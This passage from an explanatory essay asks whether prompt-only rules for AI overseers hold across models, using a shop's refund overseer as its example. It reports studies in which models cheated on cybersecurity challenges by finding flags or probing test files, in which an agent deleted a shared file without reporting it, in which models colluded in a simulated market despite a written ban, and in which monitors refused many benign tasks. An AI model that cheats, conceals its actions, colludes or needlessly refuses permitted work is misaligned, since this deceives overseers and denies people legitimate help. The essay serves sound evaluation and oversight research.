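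Escalation also carried over unevenly. Fourteen questions needed escalation to a person, and the prompt for those questions included a reminder to mark the escalation field if escalation was expected. GPT-5.5 escalated 13 of them, plus 29 questions that didn't need it. GPT-4.1-mini escalated only four of the 14 and made no unnecessary escalations. If the shop switched from a model like GPT-5.5 to one like GPT-4.1-mini without changing rule 3, its staff could go from a full inbox to an almost empty one, and most large refunds could go through without staff seeing them.

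### One rule against cheating, 22 models

A more direct test of transfer keeps a specific rule fixed and changes only the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did this with a rule in the working model's own prompt. Each of 22 models attempted the same 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. In each challenge, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The study audited all 1,518 resulting records for cheating.

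The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. All but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated passes.

The second prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the flag or solution. The third listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with the baseline to 8.5% with the harshest prompt.

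This result partly supports the text view, since a few sentences, written once and given to 22 models, removed about three-quarters of the cheating. But an operator runs a single model, which may differ from the average. Eight models still passed by cheating under the harshest prompt, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them. With 23 attempts per model under each prompt, one or two extra cheated runs could be chance, so those four increases need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The eight are firmer evidence, because the prompt had prohibited exactly what they did.

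The instructions also changed how models cheated, with less web searching and more probing of the test's infrastructure. A monitor that checked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

### Whether newer models are safer

Operators often assume that a newer model will follow the same rules at least as well as the old one, and decent evidence supports this. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI agent pressured models in long conversations, and a further search looked for simpler failures the agent had missed. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and the rate on OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2.

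However, developers train these rules into their models, and neither document contains the shop's 30-day limit. The researchers could not tell whether the gains came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. Better general training would probably help a refund overseer too, but the other two explanations give the shop much less reason for optimism. Failures persisted in some areas, including irreversible actions by agents, which are worryingly similar to paying out money.

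OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger improvement on one test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The next version shows that such progress can reverse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment made in the weeks before that model's release on November 17. With the surrounding classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, which earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the safeguards made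 up for the model's fault. SecureBio found the problem by repeating a test already used on older models, and an operator can likewise retest its own policy on a new model.

General ability is also a poor guide to judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. Humans agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

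With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It does show that a model can lead on general benchmarks and still score near chance on a test of judgment. The task is also very different from checking a delivery date. It is more relevant to overseers whose policy requires an opinion, for example to escalate anything that looks unwise.

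Opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra differ sharply depending on what people look at. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits it with very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Yet it had the lowest cheating rate in tests the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026.

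The rate comes from the reward-hacking benchmark, one of 17 in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so knowing a model's developer is not enough to predict its cheating rate.

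Mowshowitz's impressions and Gray Swan's rates can both be accurate, because a model can misread what a user wants without cheating. Neither measures overseers, but an agent's tendencies matter if the shop replaces the refund agent instead of the overseer. Suppose the overseer misses 5% of improper refunds. If 1% of the agent's proposals are improper, the shop wrongly pays 5 refunds in every 10,000 proposals. If a new agent raises that share to 20%, the shop wrongly pays 100, even though the policy and the overseer haven't changed. A new agent may also write more convincing logs, in which case the 5% miss rate would no longer hold.

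### An acceptance test for the refund overseer

The shop therefore has to test a new model on its own rules. Published scores can't replace that test, and they may still be changing on launch day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from about two hours later. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the corrected numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

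For its own test, the shop needs cases that staff have decided by hand, say 300 violations (refunds that the policy says to block or escalate) and 300 valid refunds. The shop sends all 600 to both models, with the same policy text and through the code that will run in production. An ALLOW on a violation is a miss, and a BLOCK or ESCALATE on a valid refund is a false alarm. The shop should separately count replies that the code can't read, and violations that the overseer blocks instead of escalating or escalates instead of blocking.

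A single accuracy figure would not show the errors that matter most. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge agreed with the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 outputs, but it identified none of the 11 outputs that the author had labelled as risks. Giving every output the most common label would have produced 79.6% agreement.

Suppose the shop gets these results:

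| Cases | Both models right | Only the old model right | Only the new model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 violations | 288 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 valid refunds | 262 | 3 | 27 | 8 |

The new model has more misses than the old one, 11 instead of 5, but fewer false alarms, 11 instead of 35. It is right on 578 of the 600 cases and the old model on 560, so the shop would switch if it considered only accuracy.

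Whether that is a good trade depends on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 5% of real proposals are violations, then in every 1,000 proposals the new model lets through about one more improper refund and wrongly holds up about 76 fewer customers. A lamp shop would probably accept that, but a company that relies on its overseer to prevent database deletions would not.

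Because both models judged the same cases, the shop can ignore the 288 violations that both got right and the 4 that both got wrong, and look at the 8 where they differ. If each model were equally likely to be wrong on these, the new model would be wrong on at least 7 of the 8 only 3.5% of the time. The increase in misses is therefore probably real. Some of the 8 differences may still come from random variation between runs, which the shop can check by sending each of these cases to both models ten more times.

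Staff should then read the seven new misses. Perhaps six involve final-sale lamps that customers broke a week after delivery. Rule 2 makes an exception only for items that arrived damaged, but the new model accepts any damage. The shop could add the sentence "Damage after delivery does not count", which changes no rule. It would then need to test the edit on fresh cases, because it wrote the edit to fix these ones. It also shouldn't assume that the sentence would help the old model, since different overseers fail on different rewrites. An operator that uses several models may end up with a slightly different text for each, which would make the protocol less portable than the text view implies.

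### What zero misses in 300 proves

Suppose the shop collects 300 fresh violations and the new overseer, with the added sentence, misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p = 0.99%. With a higher miss rate, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%, so the shop can put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three misses to 2.6%.

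This standard is demanding. An overseer that misses one violation in 200 on average would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, so the shop will often reject a model that was good enough. The shop may then be tempted to keep trying other models or wordings until something passes. If it tries ten candidates, each with a true miss rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The shop should set the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance, or test the winning candidate again on new cases.

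The calculation also needs 300 independent cases. Sending 30 cases ten times each doesn't provide them. Neither does writing 30 stories and making ten versions of each with different names and prices, because an overseer that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the other nine. In the worst case, the shop has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their benchmark. About three-quarters of its questions came from templates, including 20 refusal tests from a single template, and they rebuilt the set.

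Even with independent cases, the bound applies only if the 300 test cases are a random sample of the violations the overseer will see later. If 200 of them are late requests, 50 are undamaged final-sale items and 50 are refunds over $200, finding no misses bounds the miss rate on final-sale items at 5.8%, not 1%. After a January clearance sale, those items could make up most of the violations, and the 1% bound would no longer apply.

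The test puts no bound on the miss rate for a kind of violation it left out. Suppose 2% of future violations come from customers who paste a fake inspection note into their complaint, and the overseer believes every note. The overall miss rate could then be almost 3%, even though the test was sound and the arithmetic correct. OpenAI acknowledged the same limit in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. The revision states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

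Before it switches, the shop can run both models on live refunds for a few weeks to find some of the kinds of test cases that nobody thought to write. The old overseer's verdicts still control the payments, and staff review every refund on which the new one disagrees. But if both models accept the fake inspection note, their verdicts match and no one reviews the refund.

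## Retired models and failed replications

Suppose the shop publishes its test result, no misses in 300 violations, and an auditor tries to repeat it nine months later. The auditor needs the shop's files, a model that is still available, and a test that measured the right thing. Researchers who have tried to repeat published work with language models, mostly in fields other than AI oversight, have had problems with all three.

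### From 69 studies to none

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) covers 85 articles that reported experiments with language models, all from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers tried to reproduce these 18 studies and fully succeeded with none. Some studies had several faults, but the table counts each study once.

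| Stage | Studies left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Used OpenAI models | 69 | |
| Looked complete and runnable | 18 | Mostly missing or incomplete code and data (51 in all) |
| Ran after repairs | 5 | Missing files (6), withdrawn models (3), faulty code or poor instructions (4) |
| Partly reproduced | 2 | Most results differed (3) |
| Fully reproduced | 0 | Some results still differed (2) |

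Of all 85 articles, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to recover. Even if those 50 included all 16 articles that used no OpenAI model, missing material would still account for 34 of the first 51 losses. Withdrawn models caused fewer losses. Five of the 18 promising studies relied on models that OpenAI had shut down. Three of them dropped out, and the other two could be run only in part.

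Angermeir and colleagues wanted to know what an independent team could do alone, so they did not ask the original researchers for help. An auditor who has the operator's cooperation should do better than they did.

Fifty of the 85 articles gave their prompts or templates, but only 29 gave the temperature and 14 the other sampling settings. Eight identified the model only by a label such as "ChatGPT". An auditor given only the prompts and such a label would have the shop's four rules but would not know which model had served as overseer. This counts against the hope, under the text view, that outsiders can check a protocol from its published text.

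Of the five studies that ran, the one by Pan and colleagues, on translating programs between languages, differed most from its published results. They had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but in 15 new runs the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. Pan and colleagues had not named the GPT-4 snapshot they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The gap may come from a different snapshot, a difference in the setup or an error in the original figure, and there is not enough published information to tell which.

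Angermeir and colleagues ran most of the studies 30 times and considered a published figure reproducible if it fell within the 95% range of the new results. Noisy results pass this test more easily than steady ones, so the partial successes also need careful reading. One study's precision of 75.2% passed because the new runs ranged from 53.1% to 81.5%. Another study's score of 0.881 failed because the new runs stayed between 0.896 and 0.902. An auditor would probably find the second result more reassuring.

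Conferences award badges to articles whose code and data meet certain standards. Angermeir and colleagues found that, a year later, about half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials did not meet its requirements. They could not tell whether the reviewers had been lenient or the materials had stopped working, though most of the files had not changed. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and likewise found that badges often show that materials exist but don't guarantee that they run. A certificate for the shop's overseer could go out of date in the same way.

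### How long a model stays available

Only the developer can bring back a closed model after retiring it, whereas an operator can supply a missing script. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how much medical research depends on models that may soon be retired. They used a language model to identify which models researchers had used, based on the abstracts of 61,077 papers. The 50 most common models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

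In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. The figure includes open models, which Wolfrath and colleagues treated as never retiring. Among mentions of commercial models with a trackable version, the share is about 54%.

These percentages measure exposure to model retirement. Nobody tried to rerun the studies, and many might have failed for other reasons first. Abstracts tend to give a general name such as "GPT-4", so the retirement dates may not match the snapshot a team used. Wolfrath and colleagues' own count depends on a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, and they offer their code only on request.

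Publication delays make the problem worse. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The dates below are some of those Wolfrath and colleagues compiled in July 2026, using the developers' own pages where they could.

| Developer | Model | Retirement date, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 | October 23, 2026 (scheduled) |
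| OpenAI | GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 28, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 24, 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 20, 2026 (scheduled) |
| xAI | Grok 3 | May 15, 2026 |

Developers can change these schedules, and some models, including GPT-4o, had no announced retirement date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired about 16 months after its release, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 to last about as long. If the shop had adopted GPT-5 four months after its release and published its test results that day, an auditor would have had about a year to repeat the tests.

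The developers' promises of stability do not extend this period. Anthropic promises unchanged weights only for as long as the model's identifier lasts. OpenAI promises in its documentation for pinned models that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir and colleagues, who quote this promise, hoped to test it but could not, because too few of the studies had fixed a snapshot.

After the overseer model is retired, the auditor can still compare its saved verdicts with the correct ones but cannot test it on new cases. For example, the shop might discover that customers have been pasting fake inspection notes into their complaints. If the overseer is already retired and no saved case contains such a note, nobody can find out how often it would have accepted one as real.

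### Eight models and seven claims

Hosts can withdraw open models even faster. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, sent prompts to eight open models through one commercial host and asked each model to list the rules and conditions in the prompt. An auditor might want such a list to check that every rule in a policy has a test case. Sarkar made each request two to five times and measured how far the lists agreed:

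*agreement = number of items in both lists ÷ number of items in either list*

If one run lists the refund policy's four rules and another lists the same four plus the damage exception as a separate item, their agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. Average agreement ranged from 0.39 for gpt-oss 120B to 0.96 for MiniMax M2.1. All runs gave the same items in only 28% of the 127 model-prompt combinations, although most items had labels in the prompt that the model only needed to copy.

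Sarkar then audited the study itself, checking seven claims and assumptions. Only one remained strongly supported. To check the rankings, Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time.

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B is the least consistent model | Supported: it came last in 99% of the redrawn rankings |
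| MiniMax M2.1 is the most consistent model | Not supported: it came first in only 68%, and its score rests on three prompts |
| The ranking does not depend on how one merges repeated measurements | Another reasonable rule changed the results of four models |
| The average settles after a certain number of runs | It settled early in 50 or 80 of 98 cases, depending on how one reads a single setting |
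| Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu are inaccessible | Withdrawn: the likeliest cause was a time limit in Sarkar's own software |
| A consistent list is a correct list | Not supported: a more consistent model could be less accurate |
| Others can rerun the study | False: the host had withdrawn four of the eight models |

Sarkar's software recorded any reply slower than 60 seconds as a failed connection, and models that reason at length are often slow. Sarkar cannot confirm that the time limit caused the original failures, because the host has since withdrawn those models too. Length limits can cause similar problems. When Sarkar probed 11 models that were still available, eight returned unusable output under a limit of 1,500 tokens and valid output under a limit of 8,000. An auditor could easily set either limit too low and report that a working overseer was broken.

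The measurements ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026. The host withdrew four of the eight ranked models on July 15. When Sarkar checked again on August 17, about ten weeks after the last measurement, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone.

Much of the audit was still possible because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. Anyone can recalculate the results from those files and look for mistakes. Sarkar estimates that nobody could have checked half the paper if only the summary figures had survived. Likewise, an auditor has to accept the shop's figure of "578 of 600 correct" unless the shop saves all 600 replies. With those replies, the auditor can find cases where the code misread an answer or staff recorded the wrong label, even after the overseer has been retired.

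This is one study of an unusual task on one host, and two of its eight models have results for six prompts or fewer, so we cannot use it to estimate how often evaluations fail in general. But it shows that choices in the analysis can undo most of a study's conclusions, even when the models do not change.

### Errors that an exact rerun would repeat

Rerunning a test cannot reveal a fault in its design. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense, their benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, after reviewers examined it. They list three faults:

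- They had described the 75 test items as coming from established benchmarks, but the items were written directly into the program's code.
- Whenever a judge had to choose between two answers, the correct one came first. A judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect.
- One version of a factual question reversed the meaning of the answers. Suppose one version asks whether a statement is correct and another whether it is wrong. A consistent judge answers YES to one and NO to the other, and the benchmark counts this as a disagreement.

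The second and third faults distorted the results in opposite directions. The fixed order made judges look unaffected by wording, and most received a perfect consistency score on those tasks. The reversed question made every judge look more sensitive than it was. An outside team using the same items, the same models and a deterministic server would have got the same wrong figures.

The rebuilt benchmark shows each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first is right only half the time. But the rebuilding introduced new faults. At one stage, the way the program assigned wordings to items revealed the answers. At another, an attempt to balance answer lengths made some items harder than others. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that each fault had passed every check not designed specifically to detect it.

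The shop could make a similar mistake in its answer key. Suppose the person who prepares the test forgets the exception in rule 2 and marks every refund on a final-sale item as a violation. An overseer that also overlooks the exception gets a perfect score, and so does the auditor's rerun. To find the error, the auditor has to work out some of the correct verdicts from the policy without relying on the answer key, or write new cases.

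### When the results repeat

A replication can also closely match the original results. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Dai and colleagues on how well models repair faulty programs after different kinds of feedback. It used the original scripts and 394 Python tasks, with two of the original five models. GPT-4o repaired 55.6% of the programs on average, compared with 56.4% in the original study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%.

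The replication team had most of the original files, and both models were still available. It ran the Claude experiments before Anthropic deprecated the model. Scoring was also unusually stable, because software tests rather than a model decided whether a repair worked. The team still had to skip one experiment because Dai and colleagues had not published which 100 tasks they had selected.

The averages are close, but some individual results differ more. When GPT-4o received test results as feedback, it scored 78.7% on one set of tasks, down from 85.6% in the original, and 42.1% on the other, up from 37.8%. The replication still supports the instrument view, because similar equipment in a similar setup gave a similar reading. Now that Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders can no longer check the half of the replication that used it.

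An auditor will often have to replace a retired model with another. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) reran three benchmarks in which models judge answers to people seeking mental-health support. Developers had withdrawn many of the original models, so the team used newer ones.

| Benchmark | What happened to the judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench | Some stayed the same, others were new | Most differences from the original scores were below 0.05 |
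| MentalBench | GPT-4o stayed the same, others were new | Nearly identical scores in some cases, differences above 1 point in others |
| MentalChat16K | Both were new | Lower scores on nearly every measure |

The CounselBench result is weaker evidence than it seems that a new judge can replace an old one. Sprigler and colleagues single out GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 as newer judges that matched the original results, but both had been judges in the original benchmark. Some of the measures also left little room for disagreement. On toxicity, scored on a five-point scale, every judge's average for every set of answers was between 1.00 and 1.04.

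On MentalBench, the original GPT-4o judge gave nearly the same scores as before when the models writing the answers were also unchanged. The large differences were in the scores for answers from open models, particularly Qwen 3 and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that the versions of these models available now behave differently from those in the original study. They asked the original researchers where the models came from but received no reply.

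Another possible cause is the token limit. These are reasoning models, which can use part of their limit before they begin the answer. Sprigler and colleagues raised the 512-token limit for Google's models but not for these. An answer cut off early would keep its sympathetic opening but lose its advice, which would fit the GPT-4o judge's average scores for Qwen 3 of 4.65 for empathy and 2.78 for guidance. This would explain the change only if the original team had handled the reasoning differently, for example by switching it off, and nobody can check that without the original configuration.

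MentalChat16K is the clearest case of replaced judges. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Gemini Pro. Both new judges gave lower scores, especially for empathy and active listening, and less so for safety. Sprigler and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the judges on the grounds that the answers were identical. But they also describe generating 2,000 answers for this benchmark, so new answers may account for part of the difference.

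Rankings were much more stable than scores. On CounselBench, every judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first for empathy and the human-written answers last, but GPT-5 gave the human answers an average of 3.10, while Llama 3.3 gave them 4.56. A researcher who only wants to know which answers are best could use either judge, but an overseer has to decide whether each case passes, and with a pass mark of 4 these two judges would disagree about the typical human answer. An auditor who replaces a retired overseer therefore can't use the new overseer's verdicts to check the old one's, and has to measure the new one's error rates separately.

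### What open weights can preserve

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save a copy and keep it after the developer retires the model. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend using open models for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

Using an open model through a host does not provide this protection. All eight of Sarkar's models were open, and half were gone from the host within weeks. An auditor could still download one of them, such as Gemma 3 12B, and run it elsewhere. But Sarkar requested the models by name and could not verify which weights the host was running. If the auditor's results differed, the cause might be different weights or any of the serving conditions that vary between hosts of the same model. The DeepSeek and Qwen models in MentalBench were also open, and their names were not enough to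 recover the original behaviour.

The hardware needed also varies widely. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of Gemma 3 12B need about 12 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can handle. DeepSeek V3.1, which the same host withdrew, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes. To run it, an auditor would have to rent a server with many GPUs and know how to split a model across them.

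The surrounding software must also remain usable. Six of the 18 promising studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined had trouble with the versions of other programs they relied on. About a year after publication, five researchers had to build a system of containers, which package a program with the software it needs, to get just five studies running. An auditor who opens the shop's archive in 2030 may find the weights intact but no longer have a serving program that can load them.

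An open overseer may also make more errors. As with any change of model, whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed violation does, but the shop would gain an overseer that auditors can rerun for years.

As a cheaper compromise, the shop could keep its commercial overseer, run a small open model on the same test cases, and save both sets of replies along with the open model's weights and software. This follows a suggestion by Angermeir and colleagues to compare commercial models with open ones, though they have not tested whether doing so makes results easier to reproduce. After the commercial model is retired, an auditor could rerun the open model. If its verdicts match the saved ones, the policy text, the test cases and the code that reads the answers are probably unchanged. The auditor would still have to trust the shop's claim that the other set of replies came from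 the commercial overseer.

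## Whether written rules hold without outside enforcement

Rerunning the shop's test cases shows an auditor how the overseer handles those cases, but not how well the rules hold under pressure, such as from a persistent customer or a goal the agent can reach more easily by breaking a rule. In those situations, a prompt-only protocol depends entirely on the model's learned tendency to follow its system prompt. Researchers have found this tendency to be strong on some tasks and almost useless on others.

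### Where prompts work well

A project for a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether a system prompt can substitute for safety training. It compared two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1. One had little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had further training to refuse harmful requests. The project tried three kinds of system prompt, alone and in every combination: a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of specific rules.

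With a suitable prompt, the first model's refusal rate on toxic requests came within 5% of RealSafe's. It refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe on a difficult set, which included a request for a suspicious-looking email to test a company's own spam filter, and between a fifth and a tenth as many on an easier set.

RealSafe was easy to beat on needless refusals because it refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests. The two models were also built on different base models, and the project ran each test only three times. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that a prompt can outperform one particular example of safety training, but we can't infer from it how prompts compare with safety training in general.

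Watson and colleagues' superego agent is closer to the refund overseer, because it checks another model's plans. They tested it with a single general constitution on two benchmarks, using prompts from HarmBench that people wrote to get around a model's safeguards and harmful and benign agent tasks from AgentHarm.

| Measure | Model being checked | Without superego | With superego |
|---|---|---|---|
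| Harmful answers, HarmBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100% |
| Benign tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75% at first, then 50% |
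| Benign tasks refused, AgentHarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 52.3% at first, then 2.3% |

The last two rows show that many benign tasks were also refused. An equally cautious refund overseer would have turned away half to three-quarters of the customers with valid claims. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 of the refused benign tasks by hand and judged 11 of the refusals sensible, so unwarranted refusals are less common than the rows suggest, but still common.

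For Claude Sonnet 4, two revisions of the constitution brought benign refusals back to the level without a superego. The revised version refused 96.6% of harmful tasks, so the perfect score and the low rate of needless refusals did not occur together. One revision told the superego to assume that users are authorised to use any account they can access. That assumption suits AgentHarm's labels but would be a poor fit for a shop whose customers' accounts are sometimes stolen. Watson and colleagues avoided writing rules for particular test prompts, but they measured the improvement on the same benchmark that had led to the revisions, so it might be smaller on new cases.

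Both projects tested rules that prohibit conduct developers already train models to refuse. That training could reinforce the prompt, but it can't reinforce the shop's own rules.

### When breaking the rule pays

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that conflicted with language models' main goal. The models run two competing firms in a simulated market. Each round, both firms decide how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can't exchange messages, but each sees the market's history and keeps notes from round to round. They can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

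The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which collusion is tempting because it raises each firm's profit by about 25%. A product's price is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total quantity made. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Prices settle near $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they collude by each making only its cheaper product, the most profitable quantity is 60 units each, which sell at $70 for a profit of (70 − 40) × 60 = $1,800.

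Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules about competition. In the second, each firm's prompt included a constitution that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The constitution also warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but firms that broke the rules faced no penalty. The third condition replaced the constitution with enforced sanctions. A program that used no language model tracked quantities and market shares. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Each firm's prompt included its current status and penalties.

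The sanctions follow a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is about $356. If the program catches collusion a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least $1,422, which is roughly one round's normal profit.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. A complete division of the market would score 4. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

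| | No rules | Constitution only | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The constitution brought no reliable improvement. With Grok-4 Fast in both firms, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An inspector who read only the text would probably have approved it, as supporters of the intent view warn. The constitution may still have had some effect. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without it and 40 with it. If we treat the runs as independent, these counts are compatible with anything from a fall of 20 percentage points in the rate of severe collusion to a rise of 9.

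Enforced sanctions clearly worked better, but the experiment doesn't show which part of them mattered. The notices told each firm how it stood and advised it to diversify, which is more specific guidance than the constitution gave, and no condition included the notices without the fines. The researchers also adjusted the sanctions in trial runs before the main comparison but tested only one wording of the constitution. Since the program that imposed the fines used much the same measures as the final score, the firms may have learned to stay below its thresholds without competing fully in other respects.

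The sanctions did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. Except during a suspension, a firm could still divide the market and accept the fine. The shop's payment limit is stricter because it blocks any larger refund.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is what a model gives up by following the rule. In the refusal tests, a model gave up nothing by refusing, because nothing rewarded a harmful answer. The firms' prompts instructed them to maximise long-run profit, and even the constitution ended with an instruction to compete for the highest profit they could make independently. A firm that obeyed the ban on dividing the market therefore gave up some of the profit that the rest of its prompt instructed it to pursue.

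The forbidden conduct was also harder to recognise, because market division appears only over many rounds, whereas a toxic request can usually be recognised from its wording. Even an honest competitor makes more of its cheaper product (47 units against 27 in the example), and the constitution gave no figure for how much specialisation was too much. The firms may have ignored the rule for profit or failed to recognise that their choices broke it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

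Models sometimes follow a written rule even when they have an incentive to break it. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity challenges, a prompt removed most of the cheating, although cheating helped models pass. That prompt named particular acts, which left less doubt about what the rule covered. An operator who has to rely on a prompt should therefore prohibit specific acts where possible and make sure the rest of the prompt doesn't reward them.

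In the market experiment, the firms also had to restrain themselves. The refund overseer, by contrast, is a separate model whose instructions give it no goal that paying refunds would serve. The results apply more directly to a shop that saves money by removing the overseer and copying the four rules into the refund agent's own prompt. If that prompt also tells the agent to earn high customer ratings, the agent works against that goal each time it blocks a refund under rule 1.

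### Leaving the decision to software

Several research groups have tried to keep what prompts do well, which is reading ordinary language, while moving the decision into software. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, divide an overseer's work into four steps:

1. A model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, each with a single clear answer.
2. Software reads the answers from structured data, such as prices and dates, where it can. A model answers the remaining questions from the agent's record.
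3. The system writes the rules as logical formulas that refer to those facts.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks formulas mechanically, determines whether the facts satisfy all the rules.

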